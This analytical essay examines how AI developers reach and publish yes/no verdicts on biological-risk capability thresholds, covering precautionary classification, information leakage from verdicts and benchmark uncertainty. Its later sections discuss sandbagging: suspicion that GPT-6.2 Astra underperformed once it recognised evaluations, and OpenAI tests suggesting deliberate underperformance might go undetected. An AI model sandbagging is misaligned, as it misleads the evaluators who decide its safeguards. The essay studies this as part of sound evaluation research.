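Anthropic was the first to apply stronger protections without a firm verdict, in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy then tied each capability threshold to a numbered set of protections called an AI Safety Level. ASL-3 was the set for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, produce or deploy weapons, roughly today's CB-1. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but "could not rule out the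 need". Opus 4 had done clearly better on some proxy tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was comfortably below the threshold, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic explained that the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether they have crossed it.

The evidence was only part of the reason Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to apply them to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start finding flaws in them. It left open going back to the lower protections if further work showed that Opus 4 did not need the stronger ones.

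OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI believed that gains that each looked minor could together carry a model across the threshold. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, another LessWrong post, notes that ChatGPT agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. According to the post, this was the first time OpenAI argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities.

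The experts OpenAI consulted on ChatGPT agent did not agree on a simple yes. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and they saw substantial uplift for graduate students and for researchers moving between fields who already had laboratory experience. They were more doubtful about inexperienced users, who would still need practical skills and judgement, and said some of the model's errors could set back a semi-experienced person by months. They thought the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. SecureBio found that the agent was better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining sources, and about as good at other tasks.

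OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and treated it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. It again wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but placed it "on the cusp." SecureBio found the reasoning version of GPT-5 about as capable in biology as o3. OpenAI had not classified o3 as High, since ChatGPT agent was its first model in that class, according to a post by OpenAI's Boaz Barak quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. OpenAI therefore gave opposite verdicts to two models of about the same ability because its policy towards models near the threshold had changed.

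A precautionary yes therefore means only that the developer cannot confidently place the model below the level and has put the matching safeguards in place. It does not mean that the model can do what the level describes. With GPT-5, OpenAI did not even claim that the model had improved much. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who said the company could not be sure that ChatGPT agent could enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

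Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the statement about ChatGPT agent as a warning of increased danger, though the article's first sentence has a "might" that the headline leaves out. Specialists praised OpenAI's decision to classify the model as High. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, listed the classification "without definitive evidence of risk" as a best practice for other developers. Ho and Berg reached a similar view of Opus 4. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs, but they thought the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified.

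A precautionary verdict is meant to be provisional but can last a long time. OpenAI still used the word "precautionarily" for Astra fourteen months after ChatGPT agent.

### Does the procedure favour a no?

Critics of the levels had a new argument in June 2026, soon after Anthropic's narrow no on Mythos 5. According to this argument, developers are more likely to reach a verdict of "not crossed" when levels describe an end state, such as a complete weapon or the full replacement of a specialist. A developer needs evidence that the model comes close to covering the whole process to justify a yes, but can justify a no by citing one part that is missing or uncertain. Since nobody can test the whole process, a developer can always say in good faith that the evidence is suggestive but insufficient.

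Suppose a level requires five separate abilities, and an evaluator is 90% sure that a model has each one. If the five judgements are independent, the evaluator should be only about 59% sure that the model has all five. An evaluator who wants to be, say, 80% sure before announcing a yes will therefore announce a no, despite having little doubt about any single ability.

If a weapon really does require all five abilities, a model is less likely to have all of them than any one of them, so the evaluator is right to be less confident that it has crossed the level. The bias comes in when the developer treats "we have not shown that it crossed" as "it did not cross". If the probability that the model has all five is 59%, it has more likely crossed the level than not.

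Verdicts at the lower levels count against the argument. Astra fell below the threshold on one of the four High tests and still got a yes. OpenAI's experts found gaps in the help ChatGPT agent gave novices, and it also got a yes. Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof. The developer must be able to rule out the level to say no, so missing evidence counts towards a yes.

The argument fits CB-2 much better. Anthropic based its narrow no on Mythos 5 largely on what the model could not yet do. It did not treat the remaining doubt as a reason for a yes, although it had done so with Opus 4 a year earlier. The Opus 4.5 decision was similar. Benchmarks could not rule out the upper level, and Anthropic decided no after expert judgement, whereas in May 2025 a failure to rule out the lower level had led to a yes. The experts may have been right about Opus 4.5, and settling a question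 by judgement isn't the same as ignoring it. But at the upper level, failing to rule out the capability no longer meant a yes by default, as it had at the lower level.

A model can reach the Critical threshold either by enabling an expert to make something new or by completing the full cycle alone, even for a regulated agent. To conclude that a model hasn't reached it, the developer has to exclude both. OpenAI's four tests bear mainly on the first condition, because they are about novel design, which a model working on a known, regulated agent might not need. The current difficulty of running a laboratory without people may well be enough to exclude the second, but a result of none out of four doesn't show that.

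Upper levels do not have to work this way. In cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra while it still could not rule out Critical. Cyber abilities are easier to test directly, so OpenAI could expect to resolve the doubt within weeks, as it did. In biology the doubt might last for years. A precautionary yes at Critical would also halt development, while a company has much less to lose from precaution at High, where it has already built the safeguards. This does not show that the prospect of such losses decided any verdict, but it would push in the direction the critics describe.

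There is a reasonable case for defaulting to no at the upper levels. These levels describe abilities that few people have, and a model far below them should not get a yes merely because no test can prove that it lacks those abilities. The case is weaker for a model that its developer places near the border. One option is to choose the default before testing, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it decided that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections whether or not anyone had shown that it needed them.

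## How much a verdict gives away

A developer that publishes only a yes or a no wants to inform the public without revealing the evidence behind the answer. In biology, some of that evidence could help someone do harm, so it matters how much an outsider could infer from the answer alone. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, offers a way to measure this.

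### The average information in a yes or no

In information theory, a message carries more information the less likely the reader thought it was. A message the reader gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A message the reader thought 50% likely carries one bit, a message at 25% carries two, and a message the reader was sure of carries none.

Before a verdict comes out, a reader has some probability p that it will be "crossed", which leaves 1 − p for "not crossed". Weighting the information in each answer by its probability gives the average information in the verdict, which Shannon called entropy:

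H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Reader's probability of "crossed" | Bits if "crossed" | Bits if "not crossed" | Average, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit of information on average, and it conveys that much only when the reader considers both answers equally likely beforehand. The average falls as the reader becomes surer of the answer, because the expected answer adds little and the unexpected one is unlikely.

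A yes-or-no verdict gives a reader at most one bit of information on average, but a particular verdict can give more. A reader who thought "crossed" was only 2% likely receives 5.6 bits from that verdict, which is about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads five or six times in a row. The average stays low because the same reader expected "not crossed" with 98% probability, and that verdict would have given almost no information. A developer therefore can't promise in advance that any particular verdict will reveal less than a bit.

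Since p is the reader's own estimate, the same verdict gives different readers different amounts of information. By November 2026, OpenAI had been classifying its flagship models as High for more than a year. Someone who had followed this and was 98% sure of another yes for GPT-6.2 Astra got 0.03 bits from the verdict. Anthropic's no at CB-2 for Mythos 5 gave far more information to anyone who knew how close the model was to the threshold. If that person thought yes and no were equally likely, the verdict gave them one bit.

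H(p) is also the most a verdict can reveal about anything behind it, such as a test score, an expert's notes or the questions themselves. The verdict usually reveals less, because it depends partly on the people who decide. For example, a reader surprised by the yes on GPT-5 mostly learned that OpenAI had changed its policy towards models near the threshold.

### An attacker with one guess

Averages are less reassuring when somebody is trying to find out a secret. In computer science, quantitative information flow is the study of how much a system's visible output reveals about the secret data inside it. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes the usual model, in which the system is a channel that takes the secret as input and produces the observable output. For example, when a login screen rejects a password, the person typing learns that one candidate is wrong.

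In a capability verdict, the secret is the withheld evidence, such as the model's exact score on an unpublished test. The attacker is anyone trying to learn that evidence, whether a journalist, a competitor or a weapons maker.

Early work in the field used Shannon's entropy to measure a leak as the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that remains. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that this measure suits a channel that people use many times, where the average matters, but an attacker may see only one output. In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring how much an output raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

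Before seeing any output, the attacker does best to guess the most likely value of the secret, x, which succeeds with probability max p(x). After seeing an output y, the attacker guesses the value that is most likely given y. The probability of success, averaged over all outputs, is Σ p(y) · max p(x|y). The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, so it is one bit if seeing the output doubles the average chance of success.

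A system with k possible outputs can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most k. For any one output, the probability that it appears and the attacker's guess is then right can't be larger than the probability that the same guess is right whatever the output, which is at most max p(x). Adding this up over all k outputs gives at most k times max p(x). A verdict has two possible values, so it can at most double the chance of a correct guess. With a third possible value, it could at most triple it.

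Suppose a model's secret score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and a score of 99 or more counts as crossing the threshold. Without a verdict, an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing the score. The verdict is "crossed" in 2% of cases, which leaves two possible scores and a 50% chance of guessing right. In the other 98% of cases it is "not crossed", which leaves 98 possible scores and a 1 in 98 chance. Each case contributes one percentage point, so the attacker's overall chance is 2%, double the chance without a verdict. By Shannon's measure, the verdict leaks only 0.14 bits on average.

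Smith's limit is stronger than Shannon's in one respect, since it holds whatever the attacker believed beforehand. But it is also an average over the two answers, and in the example the rare "crossed" multiplies the attacker's chance by fifty. A developer that expects to publish a no can rely on the factor of two when it designs the verdict, but no longer can if the answer turns out to be yes.

The same limit applies to an attacker who would accept a nearly right score or who has several tries. Mário Alvim and co-authors introduced gain functions, which assign a payoff to every combination of guess and truth, and proved that no gain function lets the average payoff grow by a larger factor than the limit for one exact guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* reports that the result is nicknamed the "miracle" theorem. In the example, an attacker who only needs to be within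 five points of the score starts with a chance of about 11%, and the verdict can raise it to at most 22%.

*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) finds that the multiplier can exceed the usual limit for attackers who average their prospects in other ways. For example, if an attacker rates a position by the square of the chance of success, the rating quadruples even though the chance of a correct guess only doubles. This exception therefore matters little for a verdict, unless the harm from a leak rises much faster than the chance of a correct guess.

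Human judgement and error lower the limit. The general formula takes, for each output, the highest probability that any secret value produces it, and adds these probabilities together. For a verdict that follows strictly from a score, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If the evaluators are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, it is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The same limit applies to honest readers. A regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have crossed a level or not has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A verdict without error doubles that to 100%, while one from the error-prone evaluators raises it only to 90%. A developer who adds error to make the verdict less useful to spies also makes it less useful to everyone else.

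### Series of verdicts

Developers release several models a year, and outsiders can combine the verdicts. Suppose a developer judges ten successive models against one fixed level, and each model is more capable than the one before. Once one model has crossed, all later ones have too, so the series must be some number of noes followed by yeses. The change can come before the first model, after the last or at any of the nine points in between, which makes 11 possible patterns. The whole series therefore carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, compared with up to ten bits for ten unrelated yes-or-no answers.

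The 3.5 bits concern where the change occurred, and outsiders may be able to infer more from this than they would expect from so few bits. If they know from public benchmarks that each model scores about five points more than the last, they can infer from the first yes that this model is within five points above the level. They can then work out every other model's score to within five points by counting up or down. They could not do this from any single verdict, and much of the information comes from the public benchmarks.

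Real series of models are less orderly. In July 2026 OpenAI classified three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in biology in one sentence of the GPT-5.6 card. If anyone could rank the three by biological ability, a yes for the weakest would have settled the verdicts on the other two. Newer models also aren't always stronger. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High. If abilities can fall as well as rise, the verdicts on ten successive models could in principle form any of 1,024 patterns. But OpenAI still gave GPT-6.2 a yes. Precautionary classification tends to keep a line of models at yes once it gets there, so each further yes adds almost no information.

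If outsiders can choose the threshold, a series of yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a secret score almost exactly. For a score between 0 and 100, an outsider could ask whether it is above 50, then whether it is above 75 if the answer was yes, or above 25 if it was no. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width, which is less than a tenth of a point.

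The danger comes from letting each question depend on the previous answer. If someone had to name all ten levels before hearing any answer, there would again be only 11 possible outcomes, because the answers would show only how many of the levels the score had crossed, from zero to ten. A developer that wants to protect a score should therefore fix the level before testing and refuse to answer follow-up questions such as "was it close?" or "would it have crossed last year's threshold?" Fixing the level early also guards against choosing one that gives a convenient verdict.

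Revising a threshold gives away a little more information, because a developer can judge the same evidence again under each new wording. If Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 against both the old and the new text of CB-2, the two verdicts could have taken four combinations and revealed at most two bits. That is little compared with what readers would have learned about the rewording. The amount revealed would become a serious concern only if a developer revised the wording many times and published a verdict for every version.

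Several evaluators' verdicts on the same model can together reveal less than the sum of what each reveals alone. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) studies repeated outputs about one shared secret and notes that they can never leak more than the attacker's initial uncertainty, which is 3.32 bits for a secret with ten equally likely values. In simulations, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the combined leak grew with the number of outputs. Counting one bit per published verdict therefore gives a safe upper limit, but it increasingly overestimates the leak as verdicts accumulate. Repeating a verdict that follows mechanically from the same score reveals nothing new. If the evaluators make independent mistakes, though, an outsider who compares their verdicts can average out the mistakes and get closer to the truth than any one evaluator.

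### Bits are not harm

All these formulas measure how much an outsider's uncertainty shrinks, not what the outsider can do with the result. Ten bits might be only the decimal places of a test score, while a single bit might settle which of two approaches to a weapon works. The formulas also limit a yes-or-no verdict to doubling an outsider's chance of guessing correctly, but they don't specify how large that chance was to begin with. Doubling a substantial chance of guessing something dangerous matters much more than doubling a one-in-a-million chance of guessing something harmless.

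Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. Developers withhold biological findings because of these two hazards.

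A bare verdict contains almost none of that content. "The model has crossed CB-2" doesn't mention an agent or a method, and the definition of the level is already public. At most, the verdict shows that something is possible. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make others likelier to succeed in building one. A first yes at Critical could have a weak version of this effect, because it would confirm that an AI model can do what the level describes, but a weapons maker still wouldn't know what to make. This protection disappears if the question is specific enough. A yes to "can the model do this particular thing?" confirms that the thing can be done, so a narrowly worded level would give away more of the content than the broad ones OpenAI and Anthropic use.

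Bostrom's attention hazard is different because it can arise even when the information is already public. A person who wants to do harm has to search among countless options, so drawing attention to a promising one shortens the search. From a "crossed" verdict, such a person can learn which model is worth trying to trick or steal. Surprising verdicts are likely to attract the most attention, and they also carry the most bits. Another High for an OpenAI flagship draws little attention, while a first Critical in biology would be widely reported. Withholding a verdict can also draw attention, since Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire by suggesting that it is valuable. A developer can reduce the hazard by having its safeguards in place when it announces the verdict, as its own policy generally requires.

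### The threat-ideation verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had to make this trade-off in November 2026, when it published only the overall conclusion of the two pandemic-science experts who had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The card passage, which Turner reproduces, describes the test as a pilot. The experts kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist at an early stage, looking for dangerous ideas.

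OpenAI's reason for withholding the findings, that publication could be risky "by drawing attention to harmful biological insights", is close to Bostrom's attention hazard. Readers can't tell from this whether the experts found any such insights. OpenAI may have decided on secrecy before it knew the findings, which would be sensible because the decision would then reveal nothing about them. If it decided afterwards, the decision hints that the transcripts contain something worth hiding.

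The experts wrote that the model "shows weakness" in threat ideation and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. The second comment reveals more than a yes or no would, because it describes the kind of weakness. It agrees only loosely with the reviews of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was also short of new ideas but was good at recombining old ones.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to this conclusion, because the limit depends on outsiders knowing that only two outputs were possible, and the experts could have written anything. Their two sentences seem harmless, but readers have to trust that someone at OpenAI checked them. One attraction of instruments that can output only yes or no is that their verdicts need no such check.

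The conclusion "shows weakness" would have been more informative if the experts had tested GPT-6 Astra in the same way. Without a scale or an earlier model to compare with, a reader can't tell whether the weakness is shrinking. SecureBio did compare the two models and found mixed changes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of SecureBio's virology test and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but it did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

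OpenAI also did not tie the conclusion to either of its capability levels. The test simulated a non-expert looking for threats that might be new, a scenario that falls between High and Critical. A model that gives a layperson dull answers to vague prompts might still give an expert useful answers to precise ones. The result is therefore only modest evidence against a Critical verdict, although a brilliant performance under these conditions would have been alarming.

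The published passage omits how long the experts spent, how many attempts they made and how they judged originality. Such omissions are common even for tests whose results are public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, and found all of them weak on examples of test material and on details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities. OpenAI did describe the prompting style and model version.

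The published passage doesn't mention whether the experts considered sandbagging, in which a model notices that it is being evaluated and does worse than it could. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this, and he cites the experts' conclusion as one of several results that fit this explanation. The suspicion has some basis, because OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. But he also admits to worrying about sandbagging in general, and a model that is poor at original ideas would produce the same result. Someone with the transcripts might be able to tell the two apart, but nobody outside the testing group has them.

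It also matters whether OpenAI would have published a bad result. A developer that runs several secret tests and publishes only the reassuring conclusions can mislead readers even if each conclusion is true, because readers don't know about the other tests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this in the GPT-6.2 card, since the same part of the card includes Sequitur Research's finding of large improvements. But the incentive to leave out a bad result will be stronger when the test is secret, because outsiders can't find the result themselves. Now that OpenAI has publicly described the experts' test, readers can at least check whether the next flagship's card includes it, and ask why if it doesn't.

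## What a verdict hides about margin and uncertainty

A bare yes or no gives both attackers and honest readers very little information. It omits the margin, which is the distance between the measured result and the threshold, and how sure the developer is. The results behind a single verdict can vary widely, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI classified the model as High but not Critical in biology and published its scores on the eight tests it counted.

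### Eight scores behind two answers

The table compares each score with its indicative threshold. For the High tests, the upper estimate is the refusal-adjusted score. For the Critical tests, it is the better of the results from the ordinary Astra and its helpful-only version, where OpenAI gave both.

| Skill tested | Level | Score | Upper estimate | Threshold | Upper estimate against threshold |
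|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | High | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% | 104% above |
| Correcting published protocols | High | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% | 16% below |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% | 12.5% above |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | High | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 74% above |
| Predicting viral packaging | Critical | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.600 | 12% below |
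| Predicting protein function | Critical | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 33% below |
| Predicting virus–host interaction | Critical | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 40% below |
| Predicting how virus and host evolve together | Critical | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 | 34% short (lower is better) |

The verdict is "above" both for a virology score of twice the threshold and for a tacit-knowledge score that exceeds it only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. A score gets the verdict "below" whether the gap is 12% or 40%.

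The percentages in the last column are only a rough guide, because the scales start in different places. On viral packaging, a simple method that uses a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Measured from that score, Astra has covered 77% of the distance to the threshold. The remaining 23% is nearly twice the 12% shown in the column. The last test uses a logarithmic error measure. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 3.2 means that Astra typically gave the events that happened about 1/24 of the probability that a model at the threshold would have given them.

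The scores also show changes between models that two verdicts of "not Critical" hide. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released in July, on the same four Critical tests, and it too was below all four thresholds. The two models were level on viral packaging, at 0.529 and 0.528. On protein function, the score rose from 0.30 for Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and two more gains of that size would reach 0.60. One increase is weak evidence of a trend, and Astra's helpful-only version scored only 0.35, so perhaps half of the gain is noise. Even so, the scores give a reader some basis for estimating how many releases remain before a model crosses a threshold.

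### One margin worked through

OpenAI gives enough detail about TroubleshootingBench, its test on unpublished protocols, for a rough calculation of error. Scientists wrote three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, 156 in all. Before any adjustment for refusals, Astra got 48.4% right, 12 points above the 36.4% threshold.

Those questions are a sample of the many that the scientists could have written about the same skill, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n independent questions,

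SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.484 × 0.516/156) ≈ 0.040

which is 4 points. The margin is then 3.0 standard errors.

The questions are probably not independent, because a model that understands a protocol is likely to do well on all three questions about it. If ρ is the correlation between answers on the same protocol, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2ρ). At the extreme, where the three answers stand or fall together, the test has in effect only 52 questions. The standard error is then 6.9 points and the margin 1.7 standard errors. A more moderate ρ of 0.3 gives 5.1 points and 2.4 standard errors. (Astra's 48.44% is not a whole number of questions out of 156, so OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts, which would make all of these errors a little smaller.)

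Turning a margin into a probability requires a prior assumption about the model's true success rate. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely before the test, the chance that Astra's true rate is above 36.4% is about 99.9% if the questions are independent and about 96% if they come in blocks of three. Using the refusal-adjusted score would raise both probabilities. The "above" verdict on this test is therefore fairly robust to chance variation in the questions.

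Now suppose a model scores 37%. It is also above the threshold and would add the same one test to OpenAI's count. But the margin is 0.6 points and the standard error is 3.9 points, so even if the questions are independent, the chance that the model's true rate is above the threshold is about 56%.

All of this treats the 36.4% threshold as exact, although it comes from only 12 experts. The true 80th percentile, which a much larger group would approximate, might be quite different. There is a 0.8¹², or about 7%, chance that all 12 experts scored below it, in which case even the best score would give too low a threshold. The range from the fifth-best score to the best, which covers five of the 12 experts, contains the true value about 86% of the time. OpenAI's text does not give the individual scores, so the width of that range in points is a guess. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation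 of 12 points, the threshold would have a standard error of about 5. Combined with the error in Astra's score, that reduces the margin to 1.9 standard errors, or 1.4 with the questions in blocks. These figures probably understate the margin a little, because the experts and the model answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores.

### Results that land near the line

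Some models score close to thresholds. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its long virology planning task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.82, Mythos Preview 0.81 and Mythos 5 0.77. Anthropic later reported 0.81 for Mythos 5.1. Reduced to yes or no, these results would suggest that Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model in June, had lost an ability that Mythos 5.1 regained in September. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points, and did not regard it as a real loss of ability.

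Small changes in how a developer runs a test can matter as much as the choice of questions. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test that OpenAI also uses. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but their order reversed on the new one, where they scored 0.55 and 0.59. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result for Astra on a test of specialised biology from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not.

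None of these shifts changed a verdict. Anthropic's benchmark for the virology test is 0.221, the average expert's score, and a few points make no difference to a model that scores more than twice that. But shifts of two to four points would be enough to reverse the result for the hypothetical model at 37%, and a reader told only that a model is "above" can't tell which case applies.

### The cost of cutting a scale in two

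Statisticians generally advise against dichotomising, which means replacing a measured quantity with a yes or no. In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated how much information this loses, and in 2006 the statisticians Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston warned medical researchers against it.

Suppose that models' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that someone records only whether each score is above a cut. The squared correlation between the score and the yes-or-no answer shows how much of the variation in scores the answer preserves:

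r² = φ(c)² / (P(1 − P))

Here P is the share of models above the cut and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. If the cut is at the median, P is 0.5, φ(c) is 0.399 and r² is 0.64, so the split discards about 36% of the variation in the scores. A researcher looking for a weak link, such as one between computing power and biological ability, would need yes-or-no results on about 157 models to learn as much as from the scores of 100.

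The loss is smallest when the threshold is at the median. It rises to 51% if only a fifth of models are above the threshold, or only a fifth below it, and to 88% if the share is 2%. Biological capability thresholds rarely stay near the median for long. Few models, if any, have reached the upper thresholds, and nearly every recent flagship is above the lower ones, so a researcher who collected only verdicts would have little to study. The percentages are only a rough guide to the loss, because they assume scores drawn at random from a bell curve, while real scores climb from year to year.

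Verdicts also lose information unevenly. On the test of unpublished protocols, models scoring 36% and 37% get opposite verdicts, while models scoring 37% and 63% get the same one. A reader who takes the verdicts at face value may think the first two models are far apart.

A model slightly below any threshold would be nearly as useful as one slightly above it. OpenAI's reasoning about projects with many steps points toward a jump in danger, but the chance of finishing such a project rises steeply without a natural place to draw a line. For a ten-step project, it rises from 11% if each step works 80% of the time to 20% if each works 85% of the time. If danger did jump at the threshold, reducing a score to yes or no would be much less of a problem, because differences between scores on the same side would not matter.

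### Doubts that more questions would not settle

A single word combines at least four uncertainties, which differ in the direction they push and in what would reduce them.

| Uncertainty | Likely effect on the measured result | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | too high or too low | more questions and more runs |
| Placement of the threshold | too easy or too hard to cross | more experts, and tests on the people the level describes |
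| Under-elicitation | too low | better prompting, better tools, longer runs |
| Link between proxy and threat | unknown | studies of people doing laboratory work |

Sampling error is the only source of uncertainty that a standard formula covers, and it isn't always the most important. On viral packaging, OpenAI compared Astra's predictions with 1,100 measurements. If these are independent, the standard error is about 0.02 and the gap of 0.072 is about three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

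The threshold on that test is less firm because it rests on expert advice. If the experts had settled on 0.50, Astra would have been above it on the same evidence. Companies also set different thresholds for the same test. For the virology test, OpenAI uses 31% and Anthropic uses 22.1%, so a model that scored 27% would be notable at Anthropic but below the threshold at OpenAI.

Developers prefer to test models on unpublished results, but these are scarce, so using them can make the sampling problem worse. In one of OpenAI's newer exploratory tests, which Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test has only 21 experimental results, from seven academics. If OpenAI scored each prediction as right or wrong, the score of a model that got half of them right would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

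Under-elicitation means testers did not get the best performance out of the model. Unlike sampling error, it biases scores downward, since testers can miss an ability but can't easily elicit one that doesn't exist. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 eight earlier attempts at a biological design task and much more time, all three improved on every measure but one. A score a little below a threshold is therefore weaker evidence for a no than a score equally far above it is for a yes. A model can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI ran tests in which it told Astra to do this, and concluded that it would probably not catch such underperformance reliably.

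Refusals are a form of under-elicitation, and a later OpenAI release showed how much they had affected Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved life-science organisations. Infobae reports that it has the same trained parameters as Astra but refused only 9.4% of the questions on this test, against Astra's 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% without credit for refusals and 85.0% with it. These scores correspond to 47 and 51 correct answers out of 60, on either side of the threshold of 48.

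The September calculation put the model ten points above the threshold. When it answers more of the questions, it is five points above, or one question short if refusals score zero. It would need only one of the four refused questions to reach 48, and it got most of the others right, so "above" is still the better verdict. But the standard error on 60 questions is about five points, as large as the margin. Readers who saw "three out of four" in September could not have known that one of the three was so close to the threshold.

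The hardest uncertainty to measure is how well a proxy test reflects the threat. The one High test that Astra did not pass covers errors in published protocols. Ho and Berg had criticised the multiple-choice set that OpenAI adapted for it, partly because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. If they are right, neither a pass nor a fail on this test is much evidence about risk.

A model's high scores on written tests may also overstate what novices can do with its help. In a 2025 laboratory trial run by Active Site, language models helped novices less than the models' test scores might have suggested. SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts to find out why. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes,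 and the trial doesn't show how much they would help a novice.

Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory trial may overstate the danger if the task is too simple or if it supplies equipment that an attacker would have to find. It may understate the danger because it is shorter than a real attempt and its participants are less determined. Adding more questions to a written test would reduce its standard error but would not fix these problems.

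### Doubt in words

Developers often state how sure they are of a verdict. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is an early example. Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the upper threshold for weapons, a predecessor of CB-2, but added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule the threshold out with confidence. It called its conclusion on weapons "less clear" than it would like.

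Anthropic's reasons are more useful than the admission itself. In a trial with experts, participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors with Opus 4.5 than with earlier models, but the remaining errors still made their plans unworkable. Much of the doubt was about the threat rather than the model. The threshold concerned help that would raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Because information about such programmes is restricted, Anthropic had limited knowledge of who these actors are and which abilities they lack. No test score could have expressed this uncertainty, and a standard error would have implied more knowledge than anyone had.

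The wording of a verdict is a poor guide to how much doubt there is. Anthropic called its June 2026 no on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment". In September it gave a no on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", although it reported modest capability gains over Mythos 5. A reader comparing the two phrases might conclude that the more capable model was further from the threshold.

There is some evidence for that reading. In a repeat of the research-planning exercise that had given the strongest sign of Mythos 5 crossing the threshold, teams with specialists now did marginally better than teams of generalists. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to its predecessor or lower. But the graders could not reliably tell specialist plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought they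 could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic may have become more confident for good reasons, or someone may have chosen a milder phrase, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

Verdicts also conceal disagreement. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0 out of 4, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The phrase "some uncertainty" would describe a panel that agreed on a middling score just as well.

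Summaries of model cards tend to leave out doubts expressed in the body. In the body of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and that its automated tests support the view that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross it. In the executive summary, it wrote that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. Both statements are compatible with a precautionary classification, but a newspaper is far more likely to repeat the second.

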